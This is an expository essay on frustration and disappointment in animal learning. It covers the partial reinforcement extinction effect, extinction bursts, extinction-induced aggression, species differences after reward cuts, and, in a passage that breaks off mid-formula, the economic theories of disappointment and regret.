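Animals that get a reward only some of the time keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than animals that always got one. This partial reinforcement extinction effect is the reverse of what the simple learning rule predicts. Suppose a rat has a learning rate of 0.1 and stops running when its expectation falls below 1 pellet. If it has always found 10 pellets, it stops after 22 empty runs. If it has found 10 pellets half the time, its expectation starts at about 5 and it stops after 16.

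Amsel's theory explains the effect by counterconditioning. A rat that sometimes found the box empty has learned to run while anticipating frustration, so when the food stops for good, this anticipation prompts it to keep running. A rat that always found food has never run in this state, so its first few frustrations disrupt its running more.

The main rival explanation relies on memory rather than emotion. Papini and colleagues explain that when trials are close together, an animal starts each one with some trace of the previous outcome, such as the taste of food. A rat that always got food has only learned to run with that trace present, so when the food stops, the situation is unfamiliar and it runs less. A rat that got food half the time has often run after an empty box and then found food, so the absence of a trace is a familiar signal to run. In E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory, which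 *Affective–associative two-process theory* names as a rival to Amsel's, rats remember whether they got food last time, so the explanation could apply even when trials are a day apart.

A learner that tracks probabilities could also persist longer after intermittent reward, without ever being frustrated. If a box has always contained food, finding it empty once is strong evidence that something has changed. If it has contained food half the time, it would be empty four times in a row by chance one time in 16.

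Experiments with drugs and brain damage help to test Amsel's explanation, but not decisively. Green and colleagues report that the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide eliminates the partial reinforcement extinction effect in the runway, as expected if the effect depends on distress during training. Damage to the hippocampus also eliminates the effect. But the hippocampus is important for memory, and the review also describes chlordiazepoxide interfering with rats' memory of a reduced reward, so both results could fit the memory explanation.

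Transfer between situations is harder to explain by memory for the previous trial. Animals that had learned to persist in one apparatus also persisted in another, even though the response and their motivational state were different. Green and colleagues also describe rats that recovered completely from a switch to weaker sugar before the experimenters cut their reward in a runway. These rats showed no contrast in the runway, unlike rats that had had only one session with the weaker sugar. Amsel's theory predicts this transfer, because in his account the animals learn to tolerate frustration itself rather than a particular place or taste.

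But transfer is not always strong. Rick et al. (2018) looked for transfer between running for food in a runway and running in a wheel, and found a modest effect in one experiment and none in the other. An animal that gets food every time after one signal and only sometimes after another can also persist longer with the unreliable signal. *Affective–associative two-process theory* notes that Amsel's theory doesn't account for this, presumably because an animal that has learned to tolerate frustration should tolerate it after either signal.

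### Learning to escape

Faster running and persistence are both ambiguous evidence that missing a reward is unpleasant. More direct evidence comes from rats that learn something new to get away. In an experiment Wagner reported in 1963, rats jumped a hurdle to escape a signal that had accompanied the absence of expected food, but they didn't get faster with practice. They did better than the controls only because the controls slowed down.

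The psychologist Helen Daly improved the method. Senkowski and Vogel (1976) used it in *Effects of number of CS-US pairings on the strength of conditioned frustration* to vary how much frustration the rats had before the test. They put hungry rats in a white box with wet mash 45 times. They then put most of the rats in the same box with an empty food cup 10, 20 or 40 times, and a bright lamp came on each time for some of them. Finally, they opened a door so the rats could jump over a hurdle into a second box. There was no food there either, but jumping turned off the lamp.

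With the lamp, rats that had been through 0, 10 or 20 empty placements jumped faster and faster during the first day of tests. Without it, rats that had been through 10 or 20 slowed down. Among the groups with the lamp, average speed was highest after 20 empty placements. The rats given 40 were slower and showed no sign of learning to jump. Senkowski and Vogel's explanation is that after 40 empty placements the rats no longer expected food, so an empty cup no longer frustrated them. The result also suggests that the rats weren't just escaping a bright light. But the differences between 0, 10 and 20 placements weren't statistically reliable in themselves, and the experimenters added the group with 40 after testing the others.

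A plain prediction-error learner has no reason to jump, because its estimate for the white box starts high and falls towards zero but never below it, and the second box is worth nothing too. The rats' behaviour suggests that an empty box was worse when they expected food in it than when they didn't. They may have been looking for food in the second box, but then they should have become less eager as it kept turning out to be empty, and they got faster over 15 trials. The next day, rats that had been through 10 or 20 empty placements slowed down, while those that had been through none got faster still. The slowing would fit either fading frustration or giving up the search.

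Rats will also jump a hurdle to escape the smell of frustrated rats, according to *Frustration odor of rats receiving small numbers of prior rewarded running trials*. How strongly they escaped depended on how much odour the other rats had produced on that trial.

Daly and J. H. McCroskery reported in 1973 that rats would learn to press a bar if this got them out of a box that no longer contained food. Senkowski and Denny (1977), in *Frustration-mediated learning of a barpress response*, doubted that the rats were learning to escape. They repeated the experiment with an added condition, in which the experimenters responded to a press by removing the bar and leaving the rat in the box. These rats still learned to press the bar, and by the second day they were faster than the ones that got out. Rats that had never had food in the box didn't learn in either condition.

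Senkowski and Denny concluded that frustrated rats attack a new object, and that the attack becomes a habit even though no relief rewards it. When the bar had been in the box during the feeding stage, rats didn't learn to press it and were more likely to attack other things, such as the door. In a pilot study with a higher ceiling, the rats mostly ignored the bar and tried to jump out.

Their experiment weakens the case that relief taught the rats to press the bar, although being picked up by hand may have spoiled the relief for the rats that got out. It does much less to weaken the view that finding food missing is unpleasant, because rats that attack things or try to jump out when their food is missing, but not when they never had any, are clearly reacting to the loss. It also does little to undermine Daly's hurdle experiments, because jumping a hurdle isn't an obvious form of attack.

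The most important cases for the claim about good outcomes are those in which the rats still got some reward. Daly reported in 1969, and again with McCroskery, that rats also learned to escape after a reduced reward. This would be strong evidence if the rats left food behind to escape, but weaker if they ate the smaller portion first, because then they were only leaving an empty cup.

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray argued that frustration and fear share mechanisms. Freidin and Mustaca (2004) support this view, citing Daly's finding that rats learn to escape from signals of missing reward much as they do from signals of electric shock. The effects of most anti-anxiety drugs also fit Gray's view, though buspirone is an exception. If Gray is right, the case that frustration feels bad is about as strong as the case that fear does, at least for rats and similar animals. The two could still differ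 in intensity.

### How frustration fades

In Amsel's theory, an animal can be frustrated only if it expects a reward. Learning about rewards means coming to expect them, so a successful learner soon becomes capable of frustration. A rat that never learned that the alley leads to food would avoid frustration, but it would also have no reason to run down the alley.

In the theory, another way to reduce frustration is to get used to it. A rat that has often found an empty box and then found food will keep running when another rat would slow down or stop. It can still learn from the empty boxes and eventually stops if the food never returns, but it takes longer to stop and wastes more effort.

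It is less clear whether such a rat feels better or just behaves as if it did. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they got a shock, but the shock may still have hurt. Green and colleagues report that earlier training with unreliable rewards kept rats from drinking more alcohol after a cut in their sugar. If rats drink more to relieve distress, the training probably reduced the distress itself.

In Amsel's account, a rat also has to learn this tolerance through frustration. An empty box has to upset the rat before the rat can learn that food may follow, so the theory allows disappointment to lessen but not to be avoided entirely. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* describes Amsel's prediction that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder wouldn't develop this tolerance and so wouldn't persist when rewards were intermittent.

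Animals can also learn that a response has become less worthwhile even when the reward still arrives. In *Extinction of an instrumental running response in rats*, some rats learned to run for food while hungry and then ran for ten pellets when they were already full. They ran fast at first but gradually slowed to the speed of rats that had never been hungry during training. The researchers interpreted this as learning without frustration, because the food always came. A prediction-error learner could also slow down if pellets are worth less to a full rat than it had learned to expect. That would be a case of negative errors without frustration, though slower running alone can't show whether the rats minded.

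## Extinction bursts and aggression when reward stops

An extinction burst is a temporary rise in responding after a reward stops. For example, someone whose television remote has stopped working may press the button faster and harder before giving up. Extinction-induced aggression is an attack on another animal or a nearby object when a reward stops.

Extinction bursts and aggression both look like annoyance. The simple learning rule does not predict that an animal will respond more after a missing reward, let alone attack. Both behaviors would be good evidence that missing a reward is unpleasant if nothing else explained them.

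### How often responding rises

Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, found bursts in only 24% of 113 data sets, although textbooks often present the burst as a standard effect of ending a reward. The data came from applied research in which therapists had stopped rewarding a problem behaviour. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst if the behaviour in any of the first three treatment sessions exceeded its level in all of the last five sessions before treatment. Bursts occurred in 36% of cases when ending the reward was the whole treatment, and in 12% when therapists combined it with other procedures.

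*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* suggests that bursts may look uncommon partly because this definition is strict, requiring the behaviour to exceed its highest earlier level. But the definition is also lenient, because exceeding that level in any one of three treatment sessions counts. If the treatment did nothing and the behaviour varied at random, each of the eight sessions would be equally likely to be the highest, so the highest would be a treatment session 37.5% of the time. The real rate of false alarms must be lower, because treatment usually reduces the behaviour, but some of the bursts in the 24% are probably ordinary fluctuations.

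Lerman, Iwata and Wallace (1999), in *Side Effects of Extinction*, applied the same definition to 41 sets of data on people who injured themselves and found bursts in 39%. Katz (2018), in *An Analysis of the Extinction-Induced Response Burst*, groups these cases by what the self-injury had achieved. Bursts occurred in 12 of the 21 cases in which it had let the person escape something unpleasant, but in only 4 of the 17 in which it had brought something pleasant from other people, such as attention. The numbers are small, but bursts were rarer in the cases that most resemble a missing reward.

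The figures also depend on the period over which researchers average the response rate. Suppose a pigeon normally pecks a key 60 times a minute for food. When the food stops, it pecks 120 times in the first minute, then 90, 60, 30 and 10 times in the next four, and then not at all. Its rate doubles in the first minute, but it averages 62 pecks a minute over five minutes, which is barely a burst, and about 21 over 15 minutes, which looks like a steep decline.

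Katz took six pigeons through at least five rounds of five sessions with food followed by eight without. There were no bursts when responding was measured over whole sessions. Bursts sometimes appeared in the first minute, mostly in the first session without food, but not consistently. *An experimental analysis of the extinction‐induced response burst* (Katz and Lattal, 2020) reports similar results for nine pigeons, with one rise in the overall rate and inconsistent rises in the first minute. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* cites earlier work in which people pressing a button became less likely to show bursts of extra force after the first 30 seconds. It also notes that some volunteers pressed unusually hard after each short break even while the rewards continued, so a hard press isn't always a reaction to a missing reward.

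Some bursts last much longer. In *Menthol facilitates the intravenous self-administration of nicotine in rats*, rats learned to lick a spout for nicotine paired with a menthol taste. When the nicotine stopped, they licked six times as much as before, and the increase lasted three sessions. The drug may be part of the reason, but two earlier studies of nicotine in rats found no burst over whole sessions. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, call the estimates of how common bursts are "highly disparate".

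If missing a reward were always unpleasant and unpleasantness always made animals respond more, extinction bursts should be much more reliable than they are. At least one of these assumptions is wrong, and it could easily be the second, since rats whose sugar water gets weaker drink less and show several signs of distress.

### More frustration or more time

Amsel's theory can explain both the burst and rats' faster running after an empty goal box as the result of extra drive from frustration. The main rival explanation involves no emotion. An animal can't press a lever while it is eating, so it has more time to press when the food stops.

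Suppose a rat takes one second to press a lever and five seconds to collect and eat the pellet, so it presses ten times a minute. When the food stops, it could press 60 times a minute. Even if it lost half its interest and pressed only 30 times a minute, its rate would triple. But if each pellet had required 40 presses, the rat would already have been pressing about 53 times a minute, and no longer stopping to eat could raise that rate by only an eighth.

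On this account, bursts should be most common when every response brings food. Katz notes that most experiments reporting a burst had rewarded every response. Katz also describes a pigeon in an earlier study that had needed 40 pecks for each reward. After rewards stopped, it pecked at its usual rate for a few hundred pecks and then slowed down.

*The extinction burst* (Nist and Shahan, 2021) examined how the measured frequency of bursts depends on time spent with the reward and on the period analysed. *Extinction Bursts Reexamined* (Toler, 2025) tested whether bursts appear because animals no longer spend time eating, using rats and pigeons that had received food for every response. Every animal showed a burst when the food stopped, but none did after Toler excluded the responses that would have overlapped with eating. This is strong evidence against frustration as the cause of these bursts,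 because a frustrated animal should also respond faster at times when it was already free to respond.

Toler's second experiment is less decisive. Bursts were most frequent when eating suddenly ended, and weaker when pigeons still got food regardless of what they did or could earn it in another way. Shahan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *The extinction burst*, likewise found that a large alternative reward can prevent the burst in rats. Animals that still have something to eat have less spare time and less reason to be frustrated, so both explanations predict these results.

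Spare time doesn't explain why some animals also change how they respond. Katz describes an experiment from 1961 in which children pressed a window to get tokens that they could exchange for prizes. When the tokens stopped, the children pressed significantly harder. In another experiment from that year, rats held a lever down for longer once it no longer brought food. Spare time might explain the rats' longer presses, but not the children's extra force. Pressing harder could still be a sensible response to a device that seems to have failed, since some buttons do work if you press them harder.

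Stress hormones seem to contribute to at least one kind of extinction burst. In the procedure studied, a lever appears before food arrives, and the food comes whether or not the rat touches the lever. Rats come to press it anyway, and do so more in the first session without food. Green and colleagues report that removing the adrenal glands, which drastically reduces stress hormones in the blood, abolished this increase.

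Rats without adrenal glands did not show the rise, which supports the idea that a stress response drives it. If the rise came only from having more time to press, these rats should have shown it too, because their food also stopped. In the usual version of the procedure, the lever also withdraws before the food arrives, so eating hardly competes with pressing. But the adrenal glands also help to regulate energy and the balance of salt and water, so rats without them may just have been less able to respond vigorously. Giving some of these rats replacement corticosterone would help to show which loss mattered. Even if corticosterone drives the rise, it might energise rats without making them feel bad.

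*Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) concludes that bursts are learned. Experimenters gave 20 rats three pellets for every press and repeatedly stopped the food. If a burst brought the food back, the rats kept producing bursts in later rounds. Otherwise, the bursts gradually disappeared, and they didn't appear when the rats learned a new response.

A rat that has learned that extra pressing restores the food has a good reason to press more, whatever it feels. But the results also fit Amsel's theory fairly well. A rat that has been through several periods without food should be less surprised by the next one, and if it has learned to tolerate frustration, that tolerance could carry over to a new response. The experiment shows that experience can maintain or remove bursts, but not why a rat produces its first one.

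### Attacks when the food stops

Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966), in *Extinction-induced aggression*, trained pigeons to peck a key, alternating periods in which pecking brought food with periods in which it didn't. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon nearby. The original report, which Papini and colleagues quote, describes strong pecks at the throat and head, "especially around the eyes", that often pulled out feathers and bruised the skin. Some also attacked a stuffed bird, so provocation by the other bird probably doesn't explain the attacks.

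The team tested several ordinary explanations for the attacks. Birds that had been deprived of company also attacked, which suggests that the behavior didn't depend on having learned to fight other pigeons over food. The team found no sign that attacking had become a habit because food happened to return soon afterwards. Hunger did matter, since pigeons that had eaten beforehand attacked less. The attacks lasted longer if the pigeon had received more food before deliveries stopped, and were shorter when more time had passed since the last delivery. Pigeons attacked only if they had eaten the food, not if they had just seen and heard it arrive.

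Frustration would predict most of these results. A bird that has received more food presumably expects more, so it loses more when the food stops, and food is worth less to a bird that is already full. The pigeons attacked even when a signal showed that the food was about to stop, and they may have been reacting to the signal itself. After the signal, the absence of food should not have surprised them, but under temporal difference learning the signal produces the negative error, as the red light did for the monkey expecting juice.

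Azrin and colleagues concluded that the change from food to no food was "an aversive event that produced aggression". They had already studied attacks after physical blows, so it was natural for them to see the loss of food as a similar provocation. But animals also fight over food and mates, so an attack doesn't by itself show that the attacker is suffering. A hungry pigeon whose food has just run out might drive off a neighbour because the neighbour is a rival. The test with isolated birds makes it unlikely that pigeons have to learn to do this, but they could inherit the tendency.

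A drug experiment supports Azrin's interpretation a little more directly. In *Extinction-induced mirror responding as a baseline for studying drug effects on aggression* (1976), pigeons attacked a mirror at the start of each period without food. Daily injections of chlordiazepoxide, the tranquilliser that also reduces rats' reaction to weaker sugar water, sharply reduced the attacks at first and generally kept them low over 60 sessions. The attacks returned when the injections stopped. The drug had little or no effect on pecking for food, so it hadn't just made the birds sluggish. It may have relieved an anxiety-like state, but it might also reduce aggression of any kind. Testing it on pigeons that were fighting over territory would help to rule that out.

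Many other species become more aggressive when food fails to come. Green and colleagues describe these cases:

- Rats in a double alley were more aggressive towards another rat on trials without a reward than on trials with one. This comparison has the same weakness as the early runway experiments, because eating may calm a rat.
- Free-ranging squirrels learned to open a box for food and then found it empty or locked. They bit the box and flicked their tails, as squirrels do in fights. Biting a locked box is also a reasonable way to try to open it, so the tail movements are better evidence of aggression.
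- Hens and cockerels that could not get at food in a covered container threatened, pecked, gripped and chased other birds.
- Atlantic salmon and rainbow trout learned that a light came before feeding, and became more aggressive when the food was late or missing.

The fish could be frustrated, or a late meal might increase competition between hungry animals that have gathered to eat. Green and colleagues note that researchers have analysed such attacks in terms of frustration only in mammals.

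Even in mammals, aggression after missing rewards may not be a sign of distress. In two studies, mice that had received a reward only some of the time later became more aggressive in a resident-intruder test, in which an unfamiliar mouse enters the home cage. In one of the studies, the mice also moved around more, but their anxiety-like behaviour, depression-like behaviour and sociability didn't change. According to Green and colleagues, no other study has yet examined all of these together. If missing rewards distress mice, we might expect other signs of distress to appear with the aggression. The distress may have been too brief for the other tests to catch, or the missing rewards may have energised the mice without upsetting them.

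### Animals that attack less

Some rats become less aggressive after losing a reward. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which dominant male rats were given 32% sucrose for ten sessions and then only water. Immediately afterwards, each was less aggressive towards the rat it had dominated. Dominant rats given water throughout stayed as aggressive as before. In another experiment, rats that went from 32% to 2% sucrose were also less aggressive, and rats from outside the experiment were more likely to attack them than to attack rats whose sucrose hadn't changed.

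The researchers compared this to learned helplessness, the passivity that animals often show after electric shocks they can't escape. A loss that leaves a rat too subdued to defend its rank could be at least as unpleasant as one that makes it fight. But if both more and less fighting can be signs of distress, a change in fighting is weak evidence of distress unless we can predict its direction.

Green and colleagues suggest, among other explanations for the difference, that animals may become aggressive when they have had to work for the reward, as in a runway, but not when they only drink it. Results from other species make this doubtful. Azrin's pigeons attacked even when they had not had to peck for their food, and the salmon and trout only had to wait for a light. Rats might still differ from birds and fish.

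Repeated loss is a more promising explanation. The pigeons, the rats in the alley and the mice all missed rewards many times, while the dominant rats were tested after one sudden loss. An animal that has often missed a reward and then got one later may have learned that staying active can bring a reward. Experimenters could check this by randomly mixing sessions of water with sessions of 32% sucrose and testing the dominant rats for aggression after many of the water sessions. If repetition is the cause, a water session should at first make the rats fight less and, after many repetitions, make them fight more.

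Amsel thought that temperament and early experience with rewards and missing rewards shape whether an animal tends to be "aggressive or defensive". On that view, the same frustration could make one rat attack and another retreat. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to test with aggression alone because almost any result would fit.

### Vigour, attack and feeling

People can at least report whether they are angry. In one study that Green and colleagues review, women with borderline personality disorder, which often involves irritability, became angrier than healthy women after a frustrating task. The increase in their anger was related to how frustrated they felt and how aggressive they reported having been over the previous two weeks. This suggests that frustration, anger and aggression go together in people, but the aggression came before the task, so the link may partly reflect temperament.

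Vigorous responding and attacks can both occur without a bad feeling. A program that loses its internet connection may try to reconnect several times in quick succession, and a cat can attack a mouse without being upset. Extinction bursts are weaker evidence of distress than attacks are, because spare time explains at least some of them. Attacks are harder to explain as a sensible response to missing food, particularly when the target is a stuffed bird, and the drug result gives some support to interpreting them as a sign of distress.

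Neither behaviour is strong evidence about disappointment over good outcomes, because in most of these experiments the reward stopped completely. One exception is Tinklepaugh's monkeys, some of which became aggressive when they found lettuce instead of banana. A more controlled exception is the rats that were switched from 32% to 2% sucrose. They became less aggressive even though they still had something sweet to drink, so losing part of a reward may be enough to change how a rat behaves towards others. It is unclear whether those rats were miserable or only a little listless.

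## Species that learn from reduced reward without overreacting

Rats whose sugar water gets weaker drink less of it than rats that never had anything sweeter. Pigeons adjust more smoothly to a smaller reward. In one experiment, pigeons pecked ten times in a single daily trial to earn either 15 food pellets or 1, and they learned faster for 15. When the reward for the 15-pellet birds fell to 1, they gradually came to respond like birds that had always got 1, and never did worse. They clearly learned from the shortfall, and if it didn't bother them, such learning doesn't need anything like frustration.

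Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, calls the pigeons' pattern "reversed" contrast. Animals that show it respond differently to the two rewards before the cut, then adjust to the new reward without falling below the controls, as the simple learning rule predicts. Papini distinguishes this from a null result, in which animals respond the same way to both rewards even before the cut and so may not have noticed any difference.

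### Which animals overreact

Most of the results in this table come from Papini's review and from a list in *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs* (Riemer, Ellis and colleagues, 2016).

| Animal | Response to a cut in reward |
|---|---|
| Rats and mice | Contrast |
| Sheep | Contrast |
| Two species of opossum | Contrast |
| Fallow deer | Disputed |
| Dogs | Mixed |
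| Starlings | Contrast in eating |
| Pigeons | Gradual adjustment |
| Chickens | Immediate drop in eating, but not below the controls |
| Turtles | No contrast |
| Toads | Gradual adjustment |
| Goldfish | Gradual adjustment or none |
| Honeybees, bumblebees and ants | Contrast |

Riemer and colleagues count one deer experiment as showing contrast, but Papini cites it as a null result. The other mammals may also be less uniform than they look. Papini suspects that journals used to reject experiments that found no contrast, because editors saw reversed contrast as a sign that the experiment had failed.

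The opossums drank 32% sucrose and then 4%, as in the standard rat procedure, but they experienced this reduction four times. Their reaction grew each time, while rats react about equally to repeated reductions. The reason for this difference is unknown.

Starlings are the clearest exception among birds, because they do overreact to reduced reward. They found mealworms in one of three cups for 15 trials, and then turkey crumbs in all three cups for 9 trials. They ate less of the crumbs and switched between cups more often than starlings that had only been given crumbs.

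It is more surprising that honeybees seem to react more strongly to cuts in reward than to increases. According to *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants*, honeybees interrupted their feeding when a rich feeder became poorer, but not when a feeder improved. *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness* reports that cutting the reward changed foragers' behaviour more than raising it by the same amount.

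### Dogs and hens

In 2009 Mariana Bentosela's group rewarded pet dogs with food for looking the experimenter in the eye. Seven dogs that were switched from dried liver to ordinary pellets refused food more often than six that had only received pellets, but the two groups' gazing didn't differ reliably.

Riemer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 pet dogs and 21 dogs from rescue kennels. In one condition, a dog earned sausage for eight two-minute trials, dry food for the next four and sausage again in the last. In the other, it earned dry food throughout. Nearly all the dogs did both, about a week apart. In the first test, the dogs switched from sausage to dry food gazed for an average of 13.1 seconds per trial, and those that had only had dry food gazed for 12.5 seconds. When the switched dogs got sausage again, the averages were 20.8 and 11.1 seconds, so the dogs cared which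 food they got.

This experiment is larger and better than the original, but it may have missed the dogs most likely to react. The researchers excluded dogs that wouldn't eat one of the two foods, and a dog that refuses dry food may well be disappointed to get it. A dog may also keep gazing because it enjoys the attention.

In *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, Riemer, Thompson and Burman (2018) had 18 dogs extract food from four puzzle boards. After two trials with a food they liked, the dogs got a less preferred one. They switched between boards more often than when they had only had the less preferred food, but they ate just as much and were no slower to approach the boards. The team suggests that the dogs may have been searching. A dog that has just found something good has a reason to check the other boards, whether or not it feels bad. But two trials with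 the better food may have been too few to create a strong expectation.

The search explanation also fits the starlings. If losing the mealworms had been unpleasant, Amsel's theory predicts that the birds would have avoided the cup where it happened. They didn't, and neither did rats in a similar experiment in a four-armed maze.

Davies, Nicol and Radford (2015), in *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology of chickens*, measured hens' heart rates as well as their behaviour. Sixteen hens walked through a tunnel to ordinary wet mash, and another 16 to mash flavoured with orange oil, which hens like less. On the seventh trial, the first group also got orange mash. They immediately ate less, but not less than the hens that had always had it. They also gradually became slower to reach the bowl on later trials.

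Before the switch, these hens' heart rates fell by about 2.5% between seeing into the tunnel and starting to eat. On the switch trial, they fell by only 0.2%. The smaller drop might be a sign of arousal, but the evidence is marginal (P = 0.050), and the two groups did not differ reliably on that trial. The cut was also mild, since the two kinds of mash were equally nutritious and every hen had eaten both before. Davies and colleagues point out that the starlings faced a much larger change in their food.

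### Toads that work for water

Rubén Muzio, Papini and their colleagues have studied reward cuts in the toad *Rhinella arenarum*, which lives on land and drinks by sitting in water and absorbing it through its belly skin. They let toads dry out to about 80% of their normal weight, then once a day put them in an alley that led to a pool. They weighed each toad before and after to measure how much it drank.

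In a 1995 experiment, researchers rewarded some toads with 1,280 seconds in a pool of water and others with 80. The toads with longer soaks ran better. When the researchers cut the long soak to 80 seconds, these toads adjusted to the new reward but did not run worse than the toads that had always had 80 seconds. The amount of water they absorbed also depended on the current reward, not the earlier one.

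In *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* (2011), Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues cut the reward more severely by replacing the water with a salt solution in which toads neither gained nor lost weight. Their 28 toads, in four groups of seven, had 12 daily trials before the change and 12 after it. Once again, the toads that lost their water slowed down gradually. In a later experiment with a weaker salt solution, toads switched from pure water absorbed slightly less than the controls, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

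Toads also differ from rats in how they respond to unreliable rewards. Rats that have found food only some of the time keep running longer after it stops than rats that always found it. In several experiments, toads that had always found water persisted longest, as a plain prediction-error learner would.

This reversal occurs only under some conditions. Papini reports that toads resembled rats when trials were 15 seconds apart and showed the reversal when they were 300 seconds apart. This fits the explanation that persistence depends on memory of the previous trial. In the 2011 study, toads that got the neutral salt solution on half their trials persisted about as long as those that always got water.

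Muzio and colleagues conclude that toads form habits. Each reward strengthens the tendency to go down the alley, and larger rewards strengthen it more, but the toad doesn't learn what reward to expect. If so, a poorer pool doesn't violate any expectation.

A habit of this kind can still follow the learning rule exactly. Suppose it loses a tenth of its strength on every trial and gains a tenth of the size of the reward:

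new strength = 0.9 × old strength + 0.1 × reward

This is the simple learning rule with a learning rate of 0.1, rearranged. If the strength is 10 and the reward is 6, the new strength is 9 + 0.6 = 9.6, the same value a learner would reach if it expected 10, got 6 and corrected its expectation by a tenth of the error.

The toads' behaviour therefore doesn't show whether they compare the pool with a forecast or just have a fading habit. If it is a habit, they resemble the learner that kept a tally of payouts and never calculated a shortfall. They would then be a good example of learning from a reduced reward without disappointment, but they wouldn't show that an animal can register a shortfall without minding it.

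Toads can anticipate at least some outcomes. Their hearts speed up before they are immersed in very salty water, which dehydrates them, and they soon refuse to enter a goal box that contains it. It would be a little odd if they could foresee a harmful pool but not a pleasant one, although foreseeing harm may be more urgent.

### Is gradual adjustment calm?

Many of the negative results come from tests of how quickly an animal approaches or works for its reward. Rats that drink less of a weakened sucrose solution than controls may still show no contrast in how they run to it, so an experimenter who measured only their running would conclude that rats don't overreact. Starlings likewise showed contrast in how much they ate but not in how they probed the cup that had held the mealworms. Pigeons might also show contrast if someone measured their eating.

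Pigeons also attack other pigeons when food stops, which makes it hard to call them calm. Salmon and trout become aggressive when an expected meal doesn't arrive, though goldfish show no contrast effect when their reward is reduced. But Papini and colleagues note that pigeons don't seem to attack a stuffed pigeon when they get electric shocks. If even a shock doesn't make a pigeon attack, its attacks may not be a good measure of how bad it feels.

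Drug experiments suggest that pigeons and rats may behave alike for different reasons. Both persist longer after unreliable rewards, even with only one trial a day. The anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide eliminates this effect in rats but not in pigeons, while the dopamine blocker haloperidol eliminates it in pigeons and doesn't affect it in rats. This is some evidence that pigeons' persistence doesn't come from learning to tolerate an anxiety-like state, but a drug may also act differently in a bird's brain.

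Contrast can also occur without any sign of distress. Rats that regularly get 4% sucrose followed shortly by 32% drink less of the 4% than rats that get 4% both times. They seem to be waiting for the better drink. Papini reports that chlordiazepoxide and similar drugs don't change this, and that corticosterone, which prolongs the reaction to an ordinary cut in reward, doesn't either.

This makes the evidence from bees harder to interpret. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* argues that an increase in appetite is enough to explain why bumblebees accept more ambiguous options after an unexpected sip of sugar. A drop in appetite, or a search for the better feeder, might similarly explain their response to a loss.

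The evidence for frustration in rats comes from contrast, stress hormones, the effects of drugs, and rats' efforts to escape. Researchers have done far less of this work on other animals, and Papini calls the evidence for an emotional component outside mammals "scanty and inconsistent". This leaves open whether reduced reward troubles pigeons and toads.

### Why mammals might need frustration

Papini has proposed the incentive disengagement hypothesis, that frustration evolved to break an animal's attachment to a food source that has failed. Green and colleagues, who include Papini, explain that mammals have large brains and active lives, so they need a steady supply of food and need to move on quickly when it runs out. In their account, an unpleasant reaction makes the animal want to leave a place that used to attract it, so it starts looking elsewhere sooner.

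Suppose a rat expects 10 pellets at one feeding place, but the supply has fallen to 2. Another place reliably gives 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rat's expectation for the first place falls to 9.2, then 8.5, and drops below 4 only after 14 visits. If the rat also subtracts the size of its latest shortfall when it decides where to go, it values the first place at 9.2 − 8 = 1.2 after one visit and leaves.

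The rat could also leave quickly without frustration if its learning rate were high. At a rate of 0.8, its expectation would fall to 3.6 after one visit, and it would leave as soon as a frustrated rat would. But it would also abandon good places after one unlucky visit. An unpleasant reaction that occurs only after large shortfalls would prevent some of these mistakes, but so would a learning rate that rises after large shortfalls.

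The comparison between rats and pigeons fits the hypothesis fairly well. Halfway through a session, experimenters switched which of two options gave food. Pigeons kept choosing the old option for a while, whereas rats followed the outcomes of their recent choices more closely.

Other birds and insects are harder to explain. Birds evolved large brains and high activity independently of mammals, so they should face similar pressure to disengage. Starlings may have evolved frustration separately, but then it is unclear why pigeons didn't. Bees show contrast despite their tiny brains, though flying presumably takes a lot of energy. *On the nature of grief* traces disengagement further back, because cockroaches, locusts and fruit flies also stop trying to escape after shocks they can't control. Giving up on escape is different from giving up on food, but it shows that animals could disengage long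 before there were mammals. Green and colleagues say that no one has directly tested whether frustration helps people disengage from a failed reward.

If Papini is right, frustration makes mammals leave a worsening food source sooner, but they don't need it to correct their expectations. A mammal without frustration should still learn that its food has got worse, but take longer to go elsewhere. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, a region involved in taste and emotion, no longer show contrast when their sugar water gets weaker. Experimenters could test the hypothesis by checking whether these rats also stay longer than healthy rats at a worsening food source.

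## Choice experiments: disappointment and regret over good outcomes

Unlike a rat given weaker sugar water, a person can say whether a reward is bad or only less good than another, and psychologists have asked people to rate wins that could have been larger. In one experiment, students who won $8 felt good if they had just avoided losing $32, but felt neither good nor bad on average if they had just missed winning $32.

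Economists had already built comparisons like these into theories of choice, to explain why people turn down gambles that look like good value.

### How the theories value a win

In expected utility theory, the standard economic theory, a prize has the same value to a person (its utility) wherever it comes from. David Bell objected in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) that $10,000 may make someone much happier as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest one. Loomes and Sugden (1986) similarly proposed in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty* that a person forms an expectation, and that disappointment lowers an outcome's basic utility if it falls below that expectation, while elation raises it if the outcome is above.

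In the game that pays $6 or $10 with equal odds, the player expects a utility of 8 if each dollar has a utility of 1. Bell's theory adjusts the utility of each outcome in proportion to its gap from the expectation, and more steeply for shortfalls. If the adjustment is half of a shortfall and a quarter of an excess, $6 is worth 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 and $10 is worth 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.5. The game is then worth 7.75, so the player should prefer a certain $7.80. Loomes and Sugden gave shortfalls and excesses of the same size equal and opposite adjustments, which cancel in this game.

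Regret theory compares the outcome with what a different choice would have brought. Bell set out one version in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), and Loomes and Sugden published another in the same year. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, give a formula that Loomes and Sugden used as an example:

adjustment = 1 − 0.8^(utility of the outcome − utility of the forgone outcome)

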